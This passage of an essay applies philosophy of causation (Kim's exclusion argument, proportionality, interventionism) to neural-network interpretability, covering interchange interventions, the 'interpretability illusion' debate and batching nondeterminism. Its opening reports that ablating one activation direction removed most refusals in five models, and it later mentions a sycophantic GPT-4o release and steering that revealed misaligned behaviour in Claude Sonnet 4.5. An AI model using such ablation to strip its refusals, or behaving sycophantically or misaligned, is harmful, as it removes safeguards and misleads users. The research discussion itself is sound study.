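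Anyone who claims to have listed every relevant cause is also claiming that nothing else made a difference. The largest model that He and colleagues studied has 784 attention heads, which make 306,936 pairs and about 80 million groups of three. They didn't try to rule out the pairs for that model. Attention heads are also only one way of dividing a network into parts.

Some questions need much less than this. In five of the models, He and colleagues certified, using 120 to 200 trials per model, that removing a single direction (one pattern across many activations) stopped the model from refusing more than 90% of harmful requests. The models had refused between 65% and 91% of such requests before the removal and at most 1.4% afterwards. Other directions might have a similar effect, and the result doesn't explain how a model recognises a harmful request. But a developer can still learn from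 it that someone with access to the weights could easily disable the refusals.

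## Whether a demand for every cause commits one to physical reductionism

Someone who wants every cause of a network's output listed may seem to have accepted reductionism just by asking. The weights and activations are certainly causes, and they seem to be enough to produce the output, so it is hard to see what an algorithm or a belief could add to the list. As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

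1. A complete explanation of an output lists every cause of it.
2. Every output has a sufficient low-level cause, made up of the weights, the input, the arithmetic and the random draw.
3. If an effect has a sufficient low-level cause, nothing else causes it.
4. Therefore a complete explanation lists only low-level causes.

Demanding every cause commits one only to the first premise. It doesn't imply that every cause is low-level. Without the third premise, the demand may even count against reductionism, because if both the weights and an algorithm are causes, a list that omits the algorithm is incomplete.

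The weights and the rest may be complete in the sense that they are enough to produce the output, but showing that they include every cause takes a further argument. *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, which discusses the philosopher who did most to defend the third premise, objects that the notion of a "complete, independent cause" is left unanalysed.

### Kim's case for exclusion

That philosopher was Jaegwon Kim, and the third premise is a version of his exclusion principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* presents it as the principle that an event can't have more than one sufficient cause at a given time unless it is a genuine case of overdetermination. Overdetermination happens when two independent processes lead to the same effect, as when lightning strikes a house just as someone drops a lit match in the rubbish. The words "at a given time"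 allow for chains, in which one cause produces another that produces the effect.

Kim was arguing about minds. Many philosophers think that hunger depends on the brain but isn't identical to any one kind of brain activity, since humans and sharks can both be hungry for fish while their nerve cells do different things. They also think that hunger makes people eat. But the activity of nerve cells and muscles seems enough to explain why someone's arm moves towards a peach. If so, and if the movement can have only one sufficient cause, then the desire for the peach either is something physical or doesn't move the arm.

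The encyclopedia gives four arguments for the principle:

- Independent causes rarely coincide. Barns seldom burn down because of a match and a lightning strike at once, but people act on their desires hundreds of times a day. If every action had two sufficient causes, there would be an incredible number of coincidences.
- People shouldn't assume more causes than they need, and one sufficient cause is enough.
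- If Billy and Suzy throw stones that hit a window together, and either stone would have broken it, neither throw was necessary. If actions had two sufficient causes, neither the desire nor the brain activity would be necessary.
- A cause produces its effect by something like a push. If the physical push is already strong enough, a second one would either push too far or have nothing left to do.

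Exclusion doesn't determine which of two rival causes to reject, so Kim needed a further principle. *Experiments on causal exclusion* (Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo, 2022) distinguishes two that he used at different times. One is causal inheritance, the principle that a higher-level property gets all its causal power from the physical property that realises it on that occasion. If the desire causes the action, then the brain activity must cause it too, and exclusion rules out the desire as a cause.

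The other principle, downward causation, says that one higher-level state can cause another only by causing the physical state that realises the second. The network that compares two pairs of objects can illustrate this, with its activations standing in for the physical facts. If a mismatch in the first pair caused the answer "different", it would have to do so by causing the output of 0.01 that realises that answer. But the activations in the first hidden layer, together with the rest of the arithmetic, are already enough to produce that output. The mismatch therefore causes neither the output nor the answer.

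### When the total makes the difference

Suppose that a unit fires when two activations add up to more than 1. It receives 0.7 and 0.6, which total 1.3, so it fires. These two activations were sufficient, but 0.9 and 0.4 would also have made it fire. Firing required only that the total be above 1.

The philosopher Stephen Yablo made a similar point with the example of a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. When the pigeon pecks at a crimson object, most people would say that it pecked because the object was red, not because it was crimson. Yablo thought that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning specific enough to account for the effect but no more specific. By that standard, "exactly 0.7 and 0.6" is too specific for the unit, just as "crimson" is for the pigeon.

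Christian List and Peter Menzies turned a similar idea into a test, in which a cause makes the difference to an effect if the effect would occur with the cause but not without it.

| Possible cause | If it is present, does the unit fire? | If it had been absent, would the unit have stayed off? |
|---|---|---|
| The activations are exactly 0.7 and 0.6 | Yes | No, because 0.7 and 0.61 would also have made it fire |
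| The total is more than 1 | Yes | Yes |

Only the total passes the test. List and Menzies conclude that the higher-level cause often excludes the lower-level one, the reverse of what Kim expected. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics object that physical events would then lack the physical causes that physicalists say they have, while other philosophers consider this a merit.

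That would be an odd result for the unit, because lowering the first activation from 0.7 to 0.3 brings the total down to 0.9 and stops the unit firing. The first activation therefore matters, even though its exact value didn't. Which causes matter also depends on the effect being explained. If a later unit multiplies the same two activations, it gets 0.42 from 0.7 and 0.6, but 0.36 from 0.9 and 0.4. Both pairs add up to 1.3, so an explanation of that unit's exact output has to include more than the total.

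James Woodward's notion of conditional irrelevance avoids the odd result. Lower-level details are conditionally irrelevant to an effect if changing them makes no further difference once the higher-level facts are fixed. With the total fixed at 1.3, changing how much each of the two activations contributes doesn't affect the firing. Woodward can say this without denying that the activations are causes. A list of every cause can therefore include them, even though an explanation limited to the relevant causes can stop at the total.

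The pair-comparing network is a better example, because a defender of the arithmetic could object that the total in the previous one is already in the low-level description, since every unit adds its inputs. When the first pair differs, the first two hidden units have activations of either 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, depending on which object is the 1. Swapping one pattern for the other never changes the network's answer, but replacing either with 0 and 0 always does. The answer therefore depends on the mismatch, although no unit in that layer detects it by itself.

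Proportionality gives a reason to leave out some details, but we need other standards as well to identify the best explanation. If the effect is that the model wrote "Mary", the most proportional description of the prompt might be "the prompt was one of those to which this model answers 'Mary'". That description is neither too specific nor too general, but it explains nothing.

### Whether the total competes with its parts

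The four arguments for exclusion are much weaker when one cause guarantees the other. The match and the lightning were independent, so it was a coincidence that they struck together. But activations of 0.7 and 0.6 guarantee a total above 1, so no coincidence is involved. Adding that total to a list that already includes both activations also doesn't assume that anything extra exists.

The stones are also different because either one could have missed while the other hit the window, whereas the total couldn't have been 1 or less while the activations stayed the same. The activations could have been different while the total stayed above 1, so the unit needed a total above 1 to fire, but it didn't need those exact activations. The argument about pushing applies only if the unit gets one push from the activations and another from their total, which nobody believes.

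Some philosophers accept that actions have two sufficient causes and deny that this is a problem. *Causal Exclusion and Overdetermination* (2013) answers three of Kim's objections to this view: that it is implausible, that it makes mental causes dispensable, and that it conflicts with the principle that the physical world is causally closed.

Others think there is only one cause, with two descriptions. Donald Davidson held that a mental event is a physical event described in different words. In the same way, the unit's receiving 0.7 and 0.6 would be the same event as its receiving a total above 1, and a complete list of causes would contain it once. Critics reply that an event has its effects because of some of its properties and not others. A green pear tips a scale because of its weight, not its colour. If they are right, treating the total and the activations as one event leaves open which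 of its properties made the unit fire.

### What Kim could answer

Kim could accept every claim about when the unit would have fired and still deny that these claims show what caused it to fire. He thought a cause is something that produces its effect. On this view, the activations that reached the unit made it fire, and their total is just a summary of them.

He also had examples of dependence without causation. If a gun hadn't made a sound, there would have been no hole in the wall, because the gun wouldn't have gone off. But the sound didn't make the hole. Similarly, a knife's shadow doesn't cut anything. Kim worried that higher-level causes might be like shadows, present whenever the effect occurs but contributing nothing to it.

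Interventions can show that a knife's shadow doesn't cause the cut and a gun's sound doesn't cause the bullet hole. The knife still cuts when the lamp is off and there is no shadow, and the bullet still makes a hole when a silencer makes the gun quieter. But lowering the total to 1 or less always stops the unit, so the total differs from the shadow and the sound in this respect.

The philosopher Michael Baumgartner has a better objection that Kim could use. To show that a higher-level state is a cause, one would normally change it while holding everything else fixed, including the physical state beneath it. That is impossible here, because changing the total requires changing at least one of the activations. If this objection succeeds, it applies to every interchange intervention on a step of an algorithm. To change whether the first pair counts as matching, a researcher has to overwrite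 hidden units, so one can always say that the hidden units alone caused any change in the output.

Woodward replies that an experimenter needn't hold the lower-level state fixed when the higher-level state can't change unless the lower-level one does. That seems right as a rule for experiments, since otherwise no result could ever count in favour of a higher-level cause. Researchers can also change the hidden units while keeping the mismatch the same, and in the pair-comparing network this doesn't change the answer. But no experiment can show that the mismatch has some power beyond that of the activations that realise it, so interventions won't persuade Kim if this is what he means by a cause.

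The disagreement is about what causation is. Some philosophers argue that contemporary physics has no place for causes that produce their effects in Kim's sense. Researchers who study networks usually think of a cause as something that makes a difference to its effect. Geiger and colleagues, for example, describe causal explanation as finding difference-makers and answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Kim's conception also fits a network's arithmetic badly, because a number such as 0.7 doesn't produce effects in his sense, though the electric charges that store it might.

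### Frogs that detect a predator

Grasso, Albantakis and colleagues (2021), in *Causal reductionism and causal structures*, argue that a list of what caused each part of a system can miss causes even when it predicts everything the system does. They simulated simple organisms called "frogs", which eat two kinds of small bug, one on the left and one on the right. A "super-bug" is one of each joined at the tail, and it eats frogs. There are three species:

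- An F3 frog has three central neurons, for left-bugs, right-bugs and super-bugs. When the super-bug neuron fires, the frog jumps over the predator.
- An F2 frog has only the left-bug and right-bug neurons. A super-bug makes both of them fire, and together they make the frog jump over it.
- An F1 frog is half a frog, with a single neuron for either left-bugs or right-bugs. If one of each kind happen to be side by side in front of a super-bug, one leaps left, the other leaps right, and both escape by luck.

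In the F3 frog, a super-bug causes a particular neuron to fire. In a neuron-by-neuron list of causes for the F2 frog, the left half of the super-bug causes one neuron to fire and the right half causes the other. The list for the two F1 frogs is the same, even though the F2 frog has evolved a way of detecting super-bugs and the F1 frogs haven't.

To tell the cases apart, Grasso and colleagues calculate what happens if they divide the two neurons into independent mechanisms. For the F2 frog, this lowers the probability of the super-bug as the cause of the neurons' firing, and of the jump as its effect. For the F1 frogs, it changes neither probability. The researchers therefore count the two neurons in the F2 frog as a mechanism with its own cause and effect.

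Another of their examples has two inputs, both 1. One unit fires if the inputs are equal, and another copies the second input, so both units fire. The first unit would also have fired if both inputs had been 0, and the second needed only the second input to be 1. Both units fire together only when both inputs are 1, so Grasso and colleagues say the joint firing has a cause that neither firing has alone. If the first unit instead fired only when both inputs were 1, its firing would already require that state, and the joint firing would have no further cause. Someone who knows the rules can predict both systems perfectly, so their predictions won't show this difference.

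A reductionist can answer that the low-level description already includes these differences, since they are visible in the connections. An F2 frog has three sensors, and its two neurons share the middle one, while two F1 frogs have four sensors and share none. In the example with two inputs, the joint requirement also follows logically from the separate ones. These replies rebut the claim that low-level facts leave something out, but not the complaint that a list of one cause per neuron is incomplete.

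The frog example gives only limited support to higher-level causes, because two neurons acting together are still neurons. Grasso and colleagues make a separate argument about coarser descriptions, using another small system. Treating two input units as one raises their measure of causal strength from 0.46 to 0.56, and treating two time steps as one raises it from 0 to 0.28. But the measure draws on principles from integrated information theory, a controversial theory of consciousness, and Kim could object that a higher score isn't evidence that anything was produced. Their theory also keeps its own exclusion principle, which allows many mechanisms to exist together but gives each one a single cause and a single effect.

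### Whether exclusion is common sense

Kim claimed that his conclusion came from a "perfectly intuitive and ordinary understanding of the causal relation". Blanchard and colleagues tested this claim on people recruited online in the United States. They asked about imaginary plants and rocks so that beliefs about souls would not affect the answers. In one story, lizards get a harmless condition called arteritis when they eat a plant called a yorgi.

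Some of the 68 people in the first experiment read that all yorgis consist of the same heavy molecules, which crack the lizards' arteries. Others read that some yorgis instead consist of sharp molecules, which tear the arteries. Everyone then read about a lizard that ate a yorgi made of heavy molecules, and chose whether the plant caused arteritis because it was a yorgi or because of its molecules.

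If there is only one kind of yorgi, Kim can say that being a yorgi is the same thing as having those molecules. If there are two kinds, he can't say this, and his argument would rule out being a yorgi as a cause. People who shared his intuitions should therefore have blamed the molecules more often when there were two kinds, but participants blamed them less often.

In the second experiment, 322 people could answer that both explanations were true. Most of those who agreed that a yorgi is nothing more than its molecules chose "both", even when there were two kinds of yorgi. Blanchard and colleagues also varied the question, in case people think differently about production. When they asked what "physically produced" the arteritis and there were two kinds of yorgi, 77% of this group chose "both" and 13% chose only the molecules.

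The last experiment, with 218 people, is more favourable to Kim. Arteritis now also came in two forms, one of which consisted of tiny holes in the arteries. People answered separate questions about what caused the arteritis and what caused the holes. Most of those who thought a yorgi was nothing more than its molecules again said that both causes were responsible for the arteritis. But when there were two kinds of yorgi, between 64% and 71% of this group, depending on the wording, said that only the molecules caused the holes.

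So people do seem to accept exclusion when the effect is itself low-level, and they mostly don't accept downward causation. Of the 39 people in this group who said both causes were responsible for the arteritis, 24 said only the molecules were responsible for the holes. Someone with the same intuitions about GPT-2 might say that the repetition of John's name helped cause the answer "Mary", but that only the activations caused its exact probability.

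This seems a sensible position, though a survey can't show that it is true. The phrase "nothing more than" may also have influenced the results by putting off people who accept that yorgis depend on their molecules but reject reductionism. Still, the results make it harder to defend exclusion by saying that everybody already believes it.

### The weights are not the physics

Even if the exclusion principle is true, it doesn't favour the weights over beliefs and algorithms, because the weights aren't at the lowest level either. The voltages in the chip are sufficient for the words on the screen. So by the reasoning of the third premise, a weight isn't a cause if it is distinct from the physical state that stores it.

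The same reasoning could apply below the level of voltages, and critics of Kim worry that it would leave causation only at the lowest level of physics, if there is one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the related question of whether the exclusion problem extends beyond minds to biology, geology and economics. If it does, it presumably extends to arithmetic in computers. People who say that a model is "just" matrix multiplication therefore can't use exclusion to deny that its beliefs are causes while still counting the multiplication as one.

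They could say that on a particular chip, this weight is this pattern of charge, so the two don't compete. That is reasonable, but a defender of algorithms can likewise say that in a particular network, on a particular input, a step of the algorithm is certain activations. Either weights and algorithmic steps are both identical to something at a lower level and can count as causes, or the exclusion argument rules out both.

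### When batching changes the answer

What happens on the hardware can still affect a language model's output. A model can give different answers to the same prompt even when the program always picks the most probable token, with no random draw. Thinking Machines Lab investigated this in a September 2025 post, which *Notes & Learnings* (2025) credits to Horace He. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a summary by Morph, a company that sells code-editing models, reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs.

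The cause is partly rounding. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 disappears in the rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem.

The order of the additions must also change from one run to the next. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the largest source of variation is the number of requests the server processes together. Servers group requests from different users into batches, and batch size affects how the software divides up long sums. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one the model selects, which can then change the rest of the answer.

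Thinking Machines Lab replaced the operations responsible with versions that add numbers in the same way whatever the batch size. Morph reports that all the outputs then matched. This is good evidence that changes in batch size had caused the outputs to differ, because it comes from an intervention, not just from observing that answers vary when a server is busy.

So the weights and the prompt are not always a sufficient cause of the output, even without random sampling. The low-level description in the second premise has to include the order of the additions and the rounding rules. A complete list of causes for one of those 80 outputs may also have to include other people's use of the server.

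The effect of addition order on the result doesn't help physical reductionism much, because the order is still a fact about the calculation. If two chips add in the same order and round in the same way, they give the same result, even if their voltages differ. In Woodward's terms, the voltages are conditionally irrelevant once the calculation is fixed. But if a memory cell fails and changes a weight, the explanation of the output has to mention the cell, because the intended arithmetic would have given another result.

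Whether details of the machine, such as rounding, matter depends partly on the effect being explained. Rounding may explain why an answer used one of two almost equally likely words, but it is very unlikely to explain why GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John", since that preference is usually strong. Explaining every token exactly will often require facts about the machine that don't help explain the choice of name.

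### Which claim survives

Of the three claims that people call reductionism, supervenience is the one that these arguments and experiments don't undermine. They give no reason to think that two computers could be physically identical, inputs included, and run different algorithms. Batching doesn't either, since the same prompt got different answers only because the machine did the additions differently, which is a physical difference.

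Explanatory reductionism is false as a general claim, because lower-level explanations are not always better. Knowing that a unit received inputs of 0.7 and 0.6 is less useful for explaining why it fired than knowing that it needed a total above 1. A reductionist who also knows the unit's rule can work out the second fact, but only by using the total, which is already part of the higher-level explanation. Lower-level explanations are better in some cases, such as a failed memory cell or a near-tie between two tokens.

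Someone can still be a physical reductionist if they think that causes must produce their effects and that no effect can have two sufficient causes unless those causes are independent. These are substantial philosophical claims, and wanting a complete list of causes is no reason to believe either. Someone who believes them must also either identify the weights with physical states of the chip or stop counting the weights as causes.

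## How charitable readings of objections change the answer

People who criticise explanations of neural networks often say that a model is "just" doing arithmetic, that it doesn't "really" know anything, or that researchers haven't explained all of its behaviour. Few of these critics state a theory of causation. They may be expressing reductionism or a milder claim that is harder to refute, so a reply has to begin by working out what they mean.

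Under the principle of charity, when an objection could mean several things, one should answer the version that is hardest to refute, which often isn't the most extreme. A critic who says "You have not explained all of it" might be demanding a description of every multiplication, which researchers can easily dismiss. It is harder to dismiss the complaint that they never showed that the parts they left out were unimportant.

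The critic's words also limit what a charitable reader can attribute to the critic. The reader can sometimes build a better argument for the critic's conclusion than the critic gave. That argument can be useful, but it doesn't show what the critic believes.

### What a language model "really" does

Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) is a useful case because he later explained what he had meant. He considers a model that completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong". In an important sense, he writes, the user is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text, rather than who walked on the Moon.

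He then imagines BOT, a simple question-answering system that correctly tells Alice that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He argues that the language model inside BOT doesn't "really" know this, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Knowing that "Burundi" is a likely next word is different from knowing where Burundi is. Similarly, someone who knows that "little" usually follows "Twinkle, twinkle" hasn't learned a fact about the world.

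Taken literally, this is a reductionist argument that the model has no knowledge because there is none in the one description treated as fundamental. Some readers took it that way. In 2023, a critic of reductive talk about language models called the paper first-rate but treated the Moon example as a subtler version of the claim that models are just autocomplete. The critic objected that we can't tell how a trained model makes its predictions from the fact that training rewards good ones. Another reader complained that the quotation marks around "really" were misleading, because Shanahan was flatly denying that such a model could know anything.

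Shanahan cites Downes, Forber and Grzankowski in connection with this reading. They point out that a hard-nosed reductionist has no reason to stop at next-token prediction and could call models "just number crunchers". They reject that description because it leaves out the fact that training scores a model on its tokens, which "next token predictor" captures. They think "just a next token predictor" goes too far for similar reasons.

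In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan replies that he doesn't endorse reductionism and wishes he had chosen his words more carefully. For example, he had written that many tasks that demand intelligence can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and now thinks "cast as" would have been better. Following Wittgenstein's later work, he is interested in how people use words, and he did not intend to make a metaphysical claim by writing "really" or "just". When he says that language models don't literally have beliefs, he means that "belief" isn't always an appropriate word for them, even where it would suit a person who said the same thing.

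Shanahan thinks the word "belief" becomes more appropriate as a system gains abilities. A bare language model only returns probabilities. A simple chatbot does more than that, but it can't go and see whether a pot is full of water. He considers situations like this, in which someone finds something out and then acts differently, to be where the word was originally used. Systems that can see images, fetch web pages, run code or control a robot come progressively closer to such situations.

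### What changes when the claim is about words

If Shanahan had been making the literal claim, research on a model's internals could refute it. Suppose researchers found a signal that tracked whether a sentence was true, and that changing the signal changed the model's answers. An explanation that mentioned only sequence prediction would then leave out a relevant cause. The same discovery would matter much less to his claim about the word "belief", since a model with this signal still couldn't look in the pot. A camera would matter more, if the model could change its answers according to what the camera showed.

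On the charitable reading, the objection therefore implies no standard of completeness for explanations of networks, and it is compatible with higher-level explanations. Shanahan writes that we could fully trust a bare language model's reasoning only by reverse engineering it and finding a mechanism that is faithful to logic. Someone who thought that only the arithmetic could explain the output would have no reason to look for such a mechanism.

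There is good evidence that this is what he meant. In a footnote to the 2022 paper, Shanahan explains that his use of "really" doesn't assume a metaphysical fact. He is asking whether people would still use a word for something once they knew more about it. He also allows that systems based on language models could have beliefs. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), which he wrote with Beth Singler, describes current models as "surely more than 'stochastic parrots'", a phrase for systems that stitch words together without regard to meaning.

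Other sentences are harder to read this way. Shanahan writes that a bare model's internal mechanisms, "whatever they are", cannot in themselves be sensitive to whether its sentences are true. This claim is about mechanisms, and researchers could test at least part of it, so readers had some reason to misunderstand him if he meant only that the model can't check its sentences against the world.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) treats the slogan "just next-token predictors" similarly. It accepts that current models predict tokens, but recommends describing the whole system that people use, including its tools. For instance, GeneGPT, which connects a language model to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genetics benchmark, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. "Next-token predictor" accurately describes the model inside GeneGPT but leaves out the databases,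 which made most of the difference to the score.

### "You have not explained all of it"

On a literal reading of this objection, an explanation must include every detail, and nobody could finish listing every cause. Even that standard doesn't imply reductionism, because the list would also have to include any algorithms that are causes.

A more charitable reading is that researchers should show that what they left out doesn't matter. Suppose they explain a model's answers with 20 attention heads, and claim that the other heads affect the answer on fewer than 1% of prompts of a certain kind. They can replace the other heads' activations with values from randomly chosen prompts and count how often the answer changes. If the true rate were 1% or more, the probability of no changes in 299 independent trials would be at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So 299 trials without a change would be good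 evidence for the claim.

That result would apply only to the kinds of prompts and replacements the researchers sampled. A critic could reasonably ask them to also remove combinations of heads, a test that the name-choosing circuit in GPT-2 small failed. The critic could also ask for a lower error threshold, because an error on 1% of prompts may be acceptable in an explanation of how a model chooses names, but not in an explanation of why it refuses to help people build weapons.

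None of this requires reductionism, because the missing cause could be at any level. For example, a critic might complain that a list of attention heads leaves out a plan the model is following.

### "The explanation is an illusion"

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) object to interchange interventions that replace a component's activations along only one direction, often one found by distributed alignment search. They argue that the replacement can change the output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

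They illustrate this with a network that copies its input, *x*. Its three hidden units have activations of *x*, 0 and *x*, and its output is zero times the first, plus twice the second, plus the third. For an input of 1, the hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. For an input of 5, they are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5.

Copying the third unit's activation from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected, because the third unit carries the signal. Suppose a researcher instead copies the value along a direction that combines the first two units equally. The first unit's activation differs by 4 between the runs, and the replacement adds half of this to each of the two units. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5 (2 × 2 + 1). But the first unit has no connection to the output, and the second is always 0 when the network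 runs normally. The intervention changed the output by using the difference in the first unit to make the second unit nonzero.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. They searched for directions that record which of the two names comes first, and replaced the values along them with those from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. They did this in an MLP that Wang and colleagues had found unimportant, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how far the model's preference for the right name fell, as a percentage of the original logit difference. A fall of more than 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

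| What they replaced | Fall in preference | Model chose the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

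Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect of the direction in the MLP, while the direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect. Replacing the MLP's whole activation slightly strengthened the correct preference. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the network uses the direction in the residual stream but probably not the one in the MLP.

They admit that it is hard to define the true explanation that an illusion departs from. The MLP could contain two pathways that normally cancel out, and the intervention could be changing only one of them. They think this is less likely, partly because they still found such directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. This result is a good reason to doubt that training put the pathway there.

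### The reply and later research

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They consider these pathways real and think a good method should be able to find them. They also argue that a direction can be faithful even if part of it has no effect on later layers, because a network's activations naturally vary in ways that don't affect the output.

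Wu and colleagues support this with the copying network, where Makelov and colleagues regard the third unit as the obviously correct direction. When Wu and colleagues removed the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output, the same replacement gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5. So the test used to reject the direction in the MLP would also reject a good explanation.

However, this calculation depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction shorter than the original. Wu and colleagues say rescaling it to full length would make the problem worse, but in this network rescaling removes the problem, since the activations become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 3.2 + 1.8 = 5. The supposedly illusory direction then also gives 5, so we can't tell from this small network whether the test works. GPT-2 small is more informative, because the test gave clearly different results for the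 two directions there.

Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 small is weak. The direction in the MLP made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. They add that a fall in the model's preference for the right name can be misleading. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, and the other name has the rest, the measured preference falls by about 50%, but the model still chooses the right name. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such a fall still matters, because several components often contribute to the same signal and three components like this one would change the answer.

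The two teams largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the directions they found changed the answer as intended about 4% of the time in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. Read most charitably, Makelov and colleagues argue that controlling an answer through a direction doesn't show that the network normally uses that direction. Wu and colleagues can accept this and still say that the direction shows what the network can do. On this reading, the objection concerns which causes are relevant to the network's ordinary behaviour and has nothing to do with reductionism.

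Later researchers have mostly treated the problem as real. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows the advice to intervene in the residual stream. It also chooses directions by how independent they are of one another rather than by the size of their effect, so its search is less likely to pick out a dormant pathway.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) divides departures from a network's normal activations into harmless ones and "pernicious" ones, which switch on hidden pathways. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), the earlier paper found that departures were common across several methods, but its proposed remedy reduces them in general without targeting the pernicious ones. The 2026 paper therefore builds cases in which researchers know which interventions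 are misleading, and uses them to score methods for detecting such interventions.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) adds that checking the size of a change isn't enough, because an intervention can switch on such a pathway with a change no larger than the natural difference between two inputs. It also notes that even the direction Makelov and colleagues trusted had a larger effect than replacing the whole residual stream (140.7% compared with 123.6%). The network may use that direction, but the intervention can still exaggerate how much it contributes.

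### Restating objections before answering them

Christopher Potts, one of Wu's co-authors, restates several objections to his own field in Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. One is that interpretability is merely analysis, which he thinks defines the field too narrowly. He then considers what he calls a more nuanced version, that interpretability hasn't led to major innovations. He can't answer this version with a better definition, so he has to give examples.

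In one example, researchers developed a method in 2013 for identifying what influences an image classifier, then used it to find a state-of-the-art classifier. In another, studying how language models represent the positions of words helped researchers build models that handle much longer texts. Potts counts the second as interpretability "in a broad sense". A critic who meant only research on circuits could accept both examples and still maintain the objection.

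Potts also gives a strong version of the claim that interpretability is impossible, which is that as systems become more complex, accurate explanations of them may become too complex to be useful. He replies that people built neural networks, and that biologists aren't discouraged by systems that should be harder to understand. His reply is a good reason to keep trying, but it doesn't address the worry about complexity, because biologists have explained a great deal without completely explaining any animal.

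Potts makes his largest concession about safety. In 2025, a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People discovered this from its behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing its post-training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find or fix the problem, and Potts wrote that he still had no success story for safety. Anthropic's later tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 come closer to one, since changing the model's activations revealed misaligned behaviour that ordinary tests had missed.

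These objections concern whether interpretability is possible or useful, and a critic can make any of them without being a reductionist. Potts states them in stronger forms, which also makes it easier to see which ones he hasn't fully answered.

### When charity goes too far

Some people do mean the extreme claim. Kim argued for exclusion, and reading his argument as advice about choosing words would misrepresent him. Someone who says that beliefs can't cause a model's answers because multiplications do is relying on the same principle. A fair reply has to address that principle, even if a milder reading would be easier to agree with.

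A charitable reading can also be so mild that it no longer objects to anything. "It's just matrix multiplication" could mean only that computers run the network by multiplying matrices, which nobody denies. "You have not explained all of it" could mean only that more research would be welcome. Reading Friedman and Duede as only recommending that researchers study behaviour too would leave out most of their argument, because they think research on internal mechanisms won't provide the largest part of the explanation.

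One way to check a charitable reading is to see whether anyone would disagree with it. Shanahan's claim that words like "belief" need a caveat whenever people apply them to a chatbot passes this test. Cappelen and Dever think that ChatGPT understands questions, and they wouldn't accept the claim.

### When researchers say they have explained something

Researchers' claims also deserve a charitable reading. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had "fully" reverse engineered a network's algorithm. Their evidence supports this well if it means that they found the main method the network uses to add and tested it with interventions. A literal reader could still refute the claim by pointing to the hidden units that don't closely fit their formula.

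Research on editing facts shows why it matters how we read an objection. A method called ROME changes the weights of one MLP so that a model gives a new answer, such as Rome for the location of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can work by creating a pathway that the model wasn't using, whether or not the MLP stored the original fact. They don't object to the edit itself, because its purpose is to change the model. A successful edit still shows that changing this MLP can change the answer, but we need further evidence to conclude that the model keeps the fact there.

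Charity towards researchers has limits too. If "explained" means only that they found something that affects the output, dividing GPT-2 small into four blocks of layers would count as an explanation. Wu and colleagues avoid this by claiming only that an algorithm with a perfect score is a faithful explanation under the interventions that the researchers performed. A critic can then see which further interventions could show that the explanation is wrong.

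In the table below, only the first two literal readings imply reductionism, and none of the charitable ones do. The brackets give the standard of completeness each reading assumes.

| What people say | Literal reading | Charitable reading | Does it imply reductionism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's just matrix multiplication" | Only the arithmetic causes the output (every cause) | The arithmetic is enough to produce the output, so claims about anything more need evidence (enough to recompute) | Literal: yes. Charitable: no |
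| "It doesn't really know anything" | The model only predicts tokens, so it has no knowledge (every cause) | "Know" and "believe" suit systems that can check the world (no standard, because the claim is about words) | Literal: yes. Charitable: no |
| "You have not explained all of it" | Describe every detail (every cause) | Show that what you left out makes no difference (every relevant cause) | Neither |
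| "The explanation is an illusion" | The intervention revealed nothing real about the network (every relevant cause) | The network doesn't normally use the pathway that the intervention switched on (every relevant cause) | Neither |
| "Nobody can understand these models" | People can't understand anything about them (understand and predict) | Explanations short enough to follow will miss important exceptions (understand and predict) | Neither |
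| "Looking inside can't show whether a model has beliefs" | Internal evidence is irrelevant (understand and predict) | Internal evidence can't settle the question unless researchers also study behaviour (understand and predict) | Neither |
| "We have explained this behaviour" | We have found everything that produces it (every cause) | We have found the main causes under the conditions we tested (every relevant cause, within those conditions) | Neither |
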